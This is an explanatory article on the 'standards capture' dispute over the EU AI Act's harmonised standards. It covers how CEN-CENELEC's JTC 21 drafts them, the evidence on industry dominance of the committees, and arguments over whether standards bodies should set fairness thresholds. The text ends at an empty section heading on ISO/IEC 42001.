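# Industry influence over the technical standards for the EU AI Act: the "standards capture" dispute

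## How the AI Act's standards are written

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some uses outright and places its heaviest remaining duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples including software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards written by committees at two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Both organisations' members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

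Campaign groups and academics say that large technology firms and consultancies dominate those committees. This charge is usually called "standards capture", where capture means that a regulated industry steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The European Commission, which ordered the standards, replies that the work needs industry's knowledge and that public checks exist. Much of the disagreement is about who can speak, vote or refuse at each stage of the procedure.

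### What the law leaves open

Since 1985, under a policy known as the New Approach, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements". The technical detail goes into harmonised standards, which a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission explained their legal effect in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Companies may meet the law in some other way, but then they have to justify their own method.

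Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". For example, a company that sells a CV-sorting tool might find in testing that the tool shortlists qualified women less often than equally qualified men, then retrain it and narrow the gap without closing it. A standard may have to settle whether the company has done enough.

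The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It doesn't set an acceptable gap or a method for measuring one. It also doesn't specify whose judgment counts (the company's engineers, its lawyers, or job applicants), or whether the company may weigh the tool's benefits against the harm.

A standard for Article 9 could prescribe a metric, a test procedure and consultation with the people affected, or it could just tell the company to write down its own criteria for acceptable risk and keep to them. If the Commission cited either version in the Official Journal as covering Article 9, a company that followed it would get the same presumption of conformity. The people who draft the standard therefore have considerable influence over what the duty requires in practice.

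### From request to citation

The work starts with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order to the standards bodies. The Commission issued the first in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it two years later to match the final text. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), orders standards in ten areas from CEN and CENELEC, which were free to decline. Before adopting it, the Commission consulted the standards bodies, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and the member states' representatives on the European AI Board, and received an opinion from a committee set up under the EU's standardisation regulation.

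In a brief passage on risk management, the request requires the specifications to cover "all elements referred to in Article 9", use the Act's definition of risk, and treat risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life. The passage does not use the word "acceptable". A general clause calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but leaves the drafters to choose them.

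JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Danish standards body provides its secretariat. The committee has five working groups, and Working Group 2 drafts the risk management standard. The working groups are made up of individual experts appointed by the national standards bodies, and they work by consensus. Each national standards body also has a mirror committee, which settles the position that its delegation takes in JTC 21. A company, university or charity that wants to shape a standard can therefore try to get an expert into the working group drafting it, win over its national mirror committee, or both.

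The Commission is one of two kinds of participant that can speak in JTC 21 but cannot vote. It had seven officials registered as observers and counsellors when it replied to the Ombudsman. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write them. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission on their progress and on how they have included small firms and "societal stakeholders". The 2025 request requires these reports every three months, although the Commission's reply gives the interval as six.

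The other non-voting participants are the Annex III organisations, four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), environmental interests (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). They are named after Annex III of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, not the AI Act's own Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. They can still take part in drafting. SBS chairs Working Group 2, which is writing the Article 9 standard. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to the first approved standard from the beginning. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to the Commission, ECOS mostly observes.

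The drafting is slow. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), in December 2025 Working Group 2 was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft risk management standard, and was still clarifying which entities it would apply to. To save time, the group had earlier set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026.

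A finished draft goes to public enquiry, the only stage open to everyone. Any stakeholder in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member may comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. They submit comments through that body, which sets its own deadline, sometimes earlier than the European one. The working group then deals with the comments.

The next step is the formal vote, in which only the 34 national members take part. (CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up this procedure for the AI standards, as a later section discusses.) The Annex III organisations have a "right of opinion", which lets them put their position on record. In its slides for a January 2026 seminar held by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC described this right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it rarely uses it. ETUC added that it has to work through the national bodies to affect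 the outcome, and that it does not have 34 experts to send to them.

The adopted text then goes to the Commission, which decides whether to cite it. For many laws the Commission hires outside consultants to assess the text, but for the AI Act it uses its own AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must fit the legislation, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. It should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements, which is hard to reconcile with Article 9. A standard would have to interpret the law to specify when the remaining gap is acceptable for the CV tool, and without that specification the tool's maker would have to interpret the law itself.

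The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the text complies with the law. If a standard is missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so but would reconsider if the delivered standards fell short. The European Parliament and the member states can lodge a formal objection only after a standard is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. EU court rulings have made cited standards part of EU law, which has consequences for public oversight.

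### International texts and SC 42

CEN-CENELEC gave JTC 21 the job of adopting suitable international standards as well as writing its own. These come mainly from SC 42, the AI committee that the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly, where national bodies from outside Europe also vote. SC 42 is older than JTC 21 and far more productive. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more.

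JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 text unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, went to the European members for adoption on that basis in November 2025. The two committees can also share a project led by the international side, as with the standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. JTC 21 can also adapt an international text.

Adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity, and the 2025 request limits which standards can bring it. Harmonised standards should not be based on ISO or IEC texts unless these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and found it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. The ISO text defines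 risk as the effect of uncertainty, which suits an organisation pursuing its own objectives. Under that definition, a biased shortlist is a risk of lawsuits and lost customers for the seller of a CV-screening tool, whereas the AI Act is concerned with the harm to the applicant whom the tool screened out. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard for Article 17, EN 18286.

### Why fundamental rights make this case unusual

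Harmonised standards have mostly dealt with health and safety. A standard for lifts can limit the force with which a door closes. A laboratory can measure that force, and few people dispute that doors should not injure passengers. The 2025 request still reflects this older model in its recital on the purpose of harmonised standards, which lists health, safety and the environment. Its annex adds the protection of fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law, and environmental protection".

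Rights cannot be standardised in the same way. Engineers can measure the gap between men and women on the CV tool's shortlists, and a standard can usefully fix the metric and the sample size, but engineers cannot test whether the gap is unlawful. Under EU equality law, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage is allowed only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and courts decide that on the facts of each case. To address this, the request requires CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection, and to report on how they have kept the standards in line with those areas of law. It lets the two bodies decide how many such experts they need and how much weight to give them.

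### The position in December 2026

The 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays, and the deadline passed without a standard. The replacement request of 23 June 2025 gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks, and they missed that date too. At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The table shows the progress in the ten areas a month later, as reported in the ETUC newsletter.

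| Area in the request | AI Act | State of the main draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Art. 9 | Draft still under revision |
| Data governance and quality | Art. 10 | Working drafts on datasets and bias awaited |
| Record-keeping | Art. 12 | Public enquiry expected January 2026 |
| Transparency | Art. 13 | Same draft as record-keeping |
| Human oversight | Art. 14 | Same draft as record-keeping |
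| Accuracy | Art. 15 | Public enquiry expected February 2026 |
| Robustness | Art. 15 | Same draft as accuracy |
| Cybersecurity | Art. 15 | Full redraft after criticism from the Commission |
| Quality management | Art. 17 | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Art. 43 | Draft awaited, public enquiry planned by February 2026 |

Only the quality management standard has since completed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, which was about eighteen months after the original deadline. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the others as still in development.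 The company with the CV tool can therefore claim the presumption of conformity for how it organises, controls and documents its work, but it has no cited standard to follow on how much remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9.

Delays in the standards also contributed to the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have tied the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Official Journal published the law on 24 July. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list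 the late standards among the reasons for the postponement, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The 2025 standardisation request expires before either date, on 28 February 2027. Because the new dates do not depend on the standards, the maker of the CV tool must comply with Article 9 from December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished the text that explains it.

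## The case against the process and the case for it

Some critics of JTC 21 say that large companies have too much control over what it writes. Others say that no standards committee, however balanced, should decide how much bias or risk is acceptable. Many people hold both views, but a better mix of committee members would address only the first criticism. The second would require taking some questions away from standards committees. The Commission, CEN and CENELEC defend the process against both criticisms.

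### The charge that industry dominates

*Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the most detailed version of this charge. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, it also searched for them on LinkedIn, and found that just over half of those it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. Much of the investigation is about how a firm can gain more influence than one seat would give it.

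A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, if it pays the fees. A multinational can therefore sit on several national mirror committees and send an expert to JTC 21 from each, while a small German firm has only DIN. The working groups decide by consensus, and participants in a meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, so one company's position could look like broad European agreement. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments while working for the same company.

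Consultants could make industry influence harder to detect because they don't have to name their clients publicly. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large firms pay consultants to sit in national standards bodies in countries where the firms have no office. The group names no example, and the lack of disclosure makes the claim very hard to check.

Company staff also lead delegations. The group says Microsoft employees regularly head at least three, including Ireland's. It acknowledges that the rules require a head of delegation to present the position the mirror committee agreed, but it is concerned about how much discretion remains. A delegate can support the national position half-heartedly, ask a well-timed question, or "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object", as one JTC 21 expert put it. Heads of delegation have usually also helped to shape the position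 at home, since they tend to be among the few members with time to do the work.

Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that the work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that companies respond with their internal policies. A firm that already has a written procedure for testing its CV tool can submit it, whereas a trade union probably has nothing comparable. Everyone else then argues over the firm's text, and the firm has less to change if the final standard stays close to it.

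The last route is through SC 42. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international texts that meet European needs, and many company experts sit on both committees. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend the international meetings, and Dornier said that attending would double the resources they need. An anonymous member of both committees said that SC 42 texts often contained only recommendations because technology firms lobbied against requirements, which cost companies money. Only requirements can support a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 would start from a text without the provisions the AI Act needs. The group's main example is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which the next section examines.

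Following all this takes more time than most non-profits have. One non-profit expert told the group that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported similar complaints from people in JTC 21. ETUC's expert put the work on a single standard at two to ten hours a month, and a standard on AI can take five years. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair when *Bias baked in* appeared, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources.

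### The charge that standards bodies have the wrong task

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), months after the Commission proposed the law. They expected the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, and argued that the standards bodies lacked the expertise to assess fundamental rights. On this view, the fault lies with the legislators who left that assessment to them.

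Galvagna explained that the AI Act departs from the New Approach, the older model under which legislators are supposed to make the political choices and leave only technical ones to engineers. An EU law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so the people drafting a standard only have to work out how to measure and achieve them. The AI Act instead asks for "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. James Davenport, a British representative in JTC 21, gave her the example of recruitment software. No EU or UK law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women, match the applicant pool, or follow some other pattern, but a computer program needs an answer. He thought it unreasonable to ask standards bodies for an answer that policymakers had not given.

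Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical definitions of fairness can conflict, so better measurement would not settle what counts as fair. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 60 of the women and 30 of the men hold the required licence. A tool that makes no mistakes shortlists 60 women and 30 men. It treats every qualified applicant alike, yet women are twice as likely to be shortlisted. To equalise the rates, the tool would have to reject licensed women or shortlist unlicensed men. Gornet and Maxwell's own example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it penalised African-Americans by one measure of fairness, while its maker showed that it was fair by another.

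Gornet and Maxwell still see a use for standards. Drafters could define the available measures, testing methods and the steps of a risk assessment, so that regulators and judges can compare systems on the same terms. But drafters should not decide which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how large a gap is tolerable, or how much accuracy a company should give up to narrow it. A numerical limit would in effect permit a set level of discrimination, and a company that met it could call its product "fair enough" and stop improving it.

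The drafters also face a dilemma over the Act's rules on biased data, according to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025). They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the contested questions themselves, but if they seek consensus among stakeholders with diverging interests, they may never find it, because even specialists have not agreed on how to detect and reduce bias. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also recognised that the task goes beyond engineering. Her office's 2025 announcement of an inquiry referred to "broader discretionary choices" about protecting rights (reproduced in International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

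If this argument is right, giving rights groups more seats would not solve the problem. Galvagna's interviews support that conclusion, though she spoke to only a few people, before the Act was final. JTC 21 experts told her they avoided setting thresholds. Ansgar Koene, another British representative, said they "dance around" such questions because they feel they have no right to answer them. David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said a committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much intrusion into a worker's privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. The experts valued civil society groups for noticing affected people and problems that others had missed, but did not want their help interpreting the law. Galvagna recommended more participation anyway, alongside rules written by public bodies.

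However, if a standard sets no threshold, the provider chooses one, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A court may later disagree, but only if someone brings a case. Taking the question away from JTC 21 therefore makes it a public decision only if legislators or the Commission answer it. Otherwise the maker of the CV tool decides alone, without even the few consumer and union experts who sit in the working groups.

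Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer expert on AFNOR's AI committee, thinks standards should deal with fundamental rights. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she argued that the Act treats violations of rights as risks for providers to reduce, so standards about reducing risk have to cover them. Such standards could also make engineers more aware of rights. Gornet and Maxwell could accept much of this, since they too want standards to guide how companies look for these risks. They object only to standards that set how much of the risk may remain.

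### The defence of the process

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. (The Commission has since cited a survey with a different result, which the next section examines.) In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described industry's role as "central". It argued that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are also the main users of the finished standards.

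Few critics deny that this knowledge is needed. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that laws would be even more complex if they had to contain every technical detail. Davis and Schmidt add that standards bodies can move faster than legislators and that a standard gives companies legal certainty. Expertise is a good reason to let engineers decide what a system should log or how to test it against attack, but a much weaker reason to let them decide when a system's results for men and women are close enough.

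The Commission also rejected a proposal by Corporate Europe Observatory to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups to the standards committee. Members of those expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Any company that provides AI systems would fail that test, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good reason to let people with a conflict take part, but not to keep the conflict secret. Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for experts' affiliations and consultants' clients to be published, which would exclude nobody. The Commission replied that somebody would first have to assess how publishing the composition of the standards groups would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

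Defenders of the process also cite the rule on national positions, which prevents a delegate, such as the Microsoft employee who leads the Irish delegation, from substituting an employer's view for the country's. The rule gives less protection in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and write the text. It also cannot help if the same company has already influenced several mirror committees.

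The Commission says that experts in fundamental rights take part far more than they did for other product safety laws. Besides ANEC and ETUC, it names the children's rights group 5Rights, the network of equality bodies Equinet, and Algorithm Audit. The comparison with earlier laws is weak, since standards for lifts and toys raised few questions about discrimination. The EU also pays for some of this work. On average it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, and it has given SBS €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had gone "beyond what was customary" to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter.

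Industry's own statements tend to be general. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company was proud of its leading role and would ensure that standards are "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all", as Corporate Europe Observatory reported. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes a more substantial argument. Its *Europe goes protectionist on global technical standards* (2023) criticised the EU for believing that it could write standards for AI accuracy and robustness better and faster alone than the world's experts could together. On this view, SC 42 has the expertise, and using its texts makes sense. A company that sells the same CV tool on several continents would also rather build it to one standard than to three.

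Industry's involvement may also speed up the work. Jan Ellsberger, Director-General of ETSI, Europe's third recognised standards body, said that more commitment from industry makes standardisation faster, as Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. But some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large firms of deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at international level.

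### What would count as capture

*Bias baked in* mostly uses the phrase "corporate dominance". Corporate Europe Observatory did ask the Commission how it protected standard-setting from "capture" by a few large companies. Gornet and Maxwell also warn of "regulatory capture", because companies are drafting the rules that will govern them. The term comes from theory about public regulators, and its definition affects how much evidence the charge needs.

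The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

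Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with a lot at stake tends to organise better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. For example, a testing requirement that cost five companies €10 million each and saved ten million job applicants €10 each would be worth having, because the public would gain €100 million and the companies would lose €50 million. But each company would have good reason to pay an engineer to oppose it for years, while no applicant would give up an afternoon to save €10. EU grants to the Annex III organisations partly make up for this imbalance. Olson's theory predicts who will take part in JTC 21, but not what they will achieve there.

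Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought scholars alleged capture too readily. By their definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry tried to bring this about and plausibly succeeded. Gornet and Maxwell cite a much looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, "the process through which special interests affect state intervention". JTC 21 would almost automatically meet this definition, since the EU invites companies to influence the text.

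A majority of seats does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. It gives companies an opportunity to influence a standard, but their engineers might still agree on a demanding one, perhaps because their employers already comply with it. Companies also don't need a majority to steer a text. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

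A case from outside AI comes closer to capture. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna about an international standard that set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances. ANEC had gathered evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. The burns evidence provides an independent measure of the public interest, and the standard fell short of it. The evidence of intent is weaker because it rests on Giovannini's belief that the companies wanted to avoid the cost of safer materials. Galvagna wrote in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 was disregarding evidence in this way.

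The test is harder to apply to the AI standards because the public interest is harder to identify. The Act can serve as the benchmark where it is specific. For instance, it defines risk in terms of harm, so a draft that let companies weigh people's rights against profit would clearly depart from it. But the word "acceptable" is too vague to serve as a benchmark. If legislators never said how much bias is too much, it is hard to show that a committee allowed more than they intended.

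A weak standard would not prove that industry had weakened it. Suppose JTC 21 tells the maker of the CV tool to document its own criteria and sets no limit on the remaining gap. Companies may have pushed for that result, since Hallensleben said many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. But Koene gave a principled reason for the same outcome, and ETUC's own expert, Philippe Saint-Aubin, did not want standards to replace law. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see who proposed and who opposed each change, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.

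The three positions therefore disagree about who takes part, whether their participation changes the text, and whether public oversight corrects the result. A standard for lifts shows why the last two questions need separate answers. According to Giovannini, representatives of Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers did most of the drafting, and they chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite the standard.

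## Who takes part, and whether it has changed the standards

JTC 21's unpublished membership list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Two partial counts exist, and they support opposite conclusions.

### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the people involved by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It included people whose own profiles did not mention the committee if someone else's post clearly described them as involved, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society, leaving 29 outside these categories.

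More than half of the 54 worked for European companies, in fields such as telecoms and medical devices, and most of those companies had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations. That is about 13 people, roughly as many as civil society had, and they included four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM and two of Amazon. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had four. The count is therefore decent evidence that business has a majority, but showing that "Big Tech" dominates would take other evidence, about who does the work and who coordinates with whom.

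Several of the group's sources thought the list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their own membership online, but consultants have more reason to do so than civil servants because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients. That would inflate the business share. A consultant whose client wanted to stay out of sight might not disclose their membership, though.

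The members missing from the list could affect the business share more. The European Commission told the group in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, the search missed 57. The business share would then be between 39 per cent (78 of 200), if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 67.5 per cent (135 of 200), if all of them did. Business would have no majority if 22 or fewer of the 57 (at most 39 per cent) came from companies and consultancies, compared with 55 per cent of the people the group found.

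The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025. The questionnaire asked committee members and experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025). In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

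Thirteen months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged an industry majority. The reply does not explain the change. The committee's membership may have shifted, or the earlier statement may have been only an impression, because the Commission had no official figures at the time. It told the Ombudsman that it still had none. It did not give an exact share or the questionnaire's response rate, and the results are on a platform the public cannot access.

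Without a response rate, the result is hard to use. If 100 of 200 experts answered, and 55 of those 100 belonged to the four groups, the share in the whole committee could be anything from 27.5 to 77.5 per cent, depending on the 100 who didn't answer. Those who did answer may also be unrepresentative, because a diversity survey from a task group led by a trade unionist probably appeals more to experts who already care about diversity.

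The two counts also use different categories. Corporate Europe Observatory put consultants with business, whereas a consultant filling in the questionnaire might reasonably tick "independent". If all 24 consultants on the group's list did so, they, the academics and civil society would together make up 60 of the 143 people listed, or 42 per cent. The list would then have a non-industry majority if at least 12 of the 29 uncategorised people were public officials, so the two counts could describe the same committee. Neither count distinguishes consultants paid by technology firms from those with no technology clients, who really are independent.

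### The national committees and SC 42

The evidence is better for three of the national mirror committees, because their standards bodies publish the committees' membership. These committees also matter more at the formal vote. The table compares Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for the three with its figures for JTC 21.

| Committee | People counted | Business | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
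|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches |

Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each have several people on the French committee. A quarter of the British committee's members represent large corporations or multinationals, including Google and Meta. Civil society is weaker in these national committees than in JTC 21 itself, so it has less influence on the vote than its presence in the working groups suggests. But these are three of 34 national members, and committees that publish their membership may not be typical of those that don't.

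National bodies also differ in how much they help outsiders take part. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered a survey had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics join national standardisation work, while four had one for all of these groups. A charity that wants to join a mirror committee may therefore have to work out the procedure alone.

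Much less is known about SC 42, the international AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's only statistics come from a 2004 study of ISO standards, done years before SC 42 existed. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. For SC 42 itself, the group relies on insiders, who described it as almost exclusively Big Tech, and on where the committee's leaders work. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chairs the committee, and staff of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA lead some of its working groups. CEN and CENELEC's progress chart named an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards relevant to JTC 21, and six of those editors worked for companies.

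Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found a more mixed picture. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. But others said that Global South countries often abstained because they could not follow the discussions closely, while richer countries sent much larger delegations. Several also said that large technology companies placed experts in more than one national committee, which independently supports what Corporate Europe Observatory's sources had said about Europe. Each country has one vote, so a company can gain more by persuading several small delegations than by sending more people to one.

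### Time, money and posts

Counting participants gives the same weight to an expert who attends every meeting and one who reads the occasional email. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom Big Tech pays well to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in". Those figures probably aren't typical, since few people work 80 hours a week, but other interview studies found the same kind of gap. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated by a lack of time and money. In earlier interviews by Galvagna, most experts saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

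The work is also hard to learn. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, longer than many charities' project grants last. The workload is heavy for everyone. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that JTC 21 had circulated a health and safety paper in March 2025 with tips for experts under stress. A company can divide the meetings among its team, but an academic working alone has to miss some. The people at a meeting can therefore differ a lot from the official list of participants. An expert active in JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had been "the only European in the room, period" at some meetings.

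ETUC reported that the task group planned to compare its questionnaire with attendance records from JTC 21's plenary meetings. Attendance would be a better measure of participation than membership, though plenaries mostly deal with strategy and the working groups write the standards.

EU money makes up for some of the gap. The Commission's grants to the Annex III organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and its own evaluation concluded in June 2025 that they mostly offset what these organisations spend on standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory said the funding was often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant may cover an organisation's current work but not the extra work it would need to do to keep up. ETUC's average of €366,000 a year would pay for fewer than five people at €80,000 each, and they would have to follow standards in every sector where workers have an interest.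 The Commission also funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme and has offered grants for recruiting experts from civil society, academia and small firms. Even so, the experts Corporate Europe Observatory describes typically paid for their own travel and hotels.

The Annex III organisations also have some influence through their posts. SBS leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory says working group leaders in SC 42 have significant power because they decide when the group has reached consensus. If that is also true in JTC 21, a small-business representative has this power over some of the most important standards under the Act. This is a check on the largest firms, but less of one on industry as a whole, because small companies that sell AI also want compliance to be cheap.

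The Inclusiveness task group can make it easier for people to join, but it has less direct influence on the text because it does not draft the standards. SBS and ETUC proposed the group, and JTC 21 set it up in January 2023. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC became co-chair in 2025. It meets monthly, with a few industry members and the Commission taking part, and its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC wrote to the Ombudsman. After the questionnaire, the group proposed measures to make the process more inclusive, but these are on the same closed platform as the questionnaire's results.

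Wider participation can also slow the work down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained about newcomers who could not attend regularly and who reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed. This problem comes with giving part-time participants a say, and companies with full-time staff hardly face it.

Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were very active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights. One big AI developer, OpenAI, was largely absent from international standards work, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, who said it had no tradition of such work and little incentive to learn. The advantage belongs mainly to older firms with departments that have worked on standards for decades.

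Corporate hosting of meetings has also attracted attention. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national standards body chooses the venue, and that the plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. A sponsored meeting is poor evidence of influence on a standard, though it may look bad.

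### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

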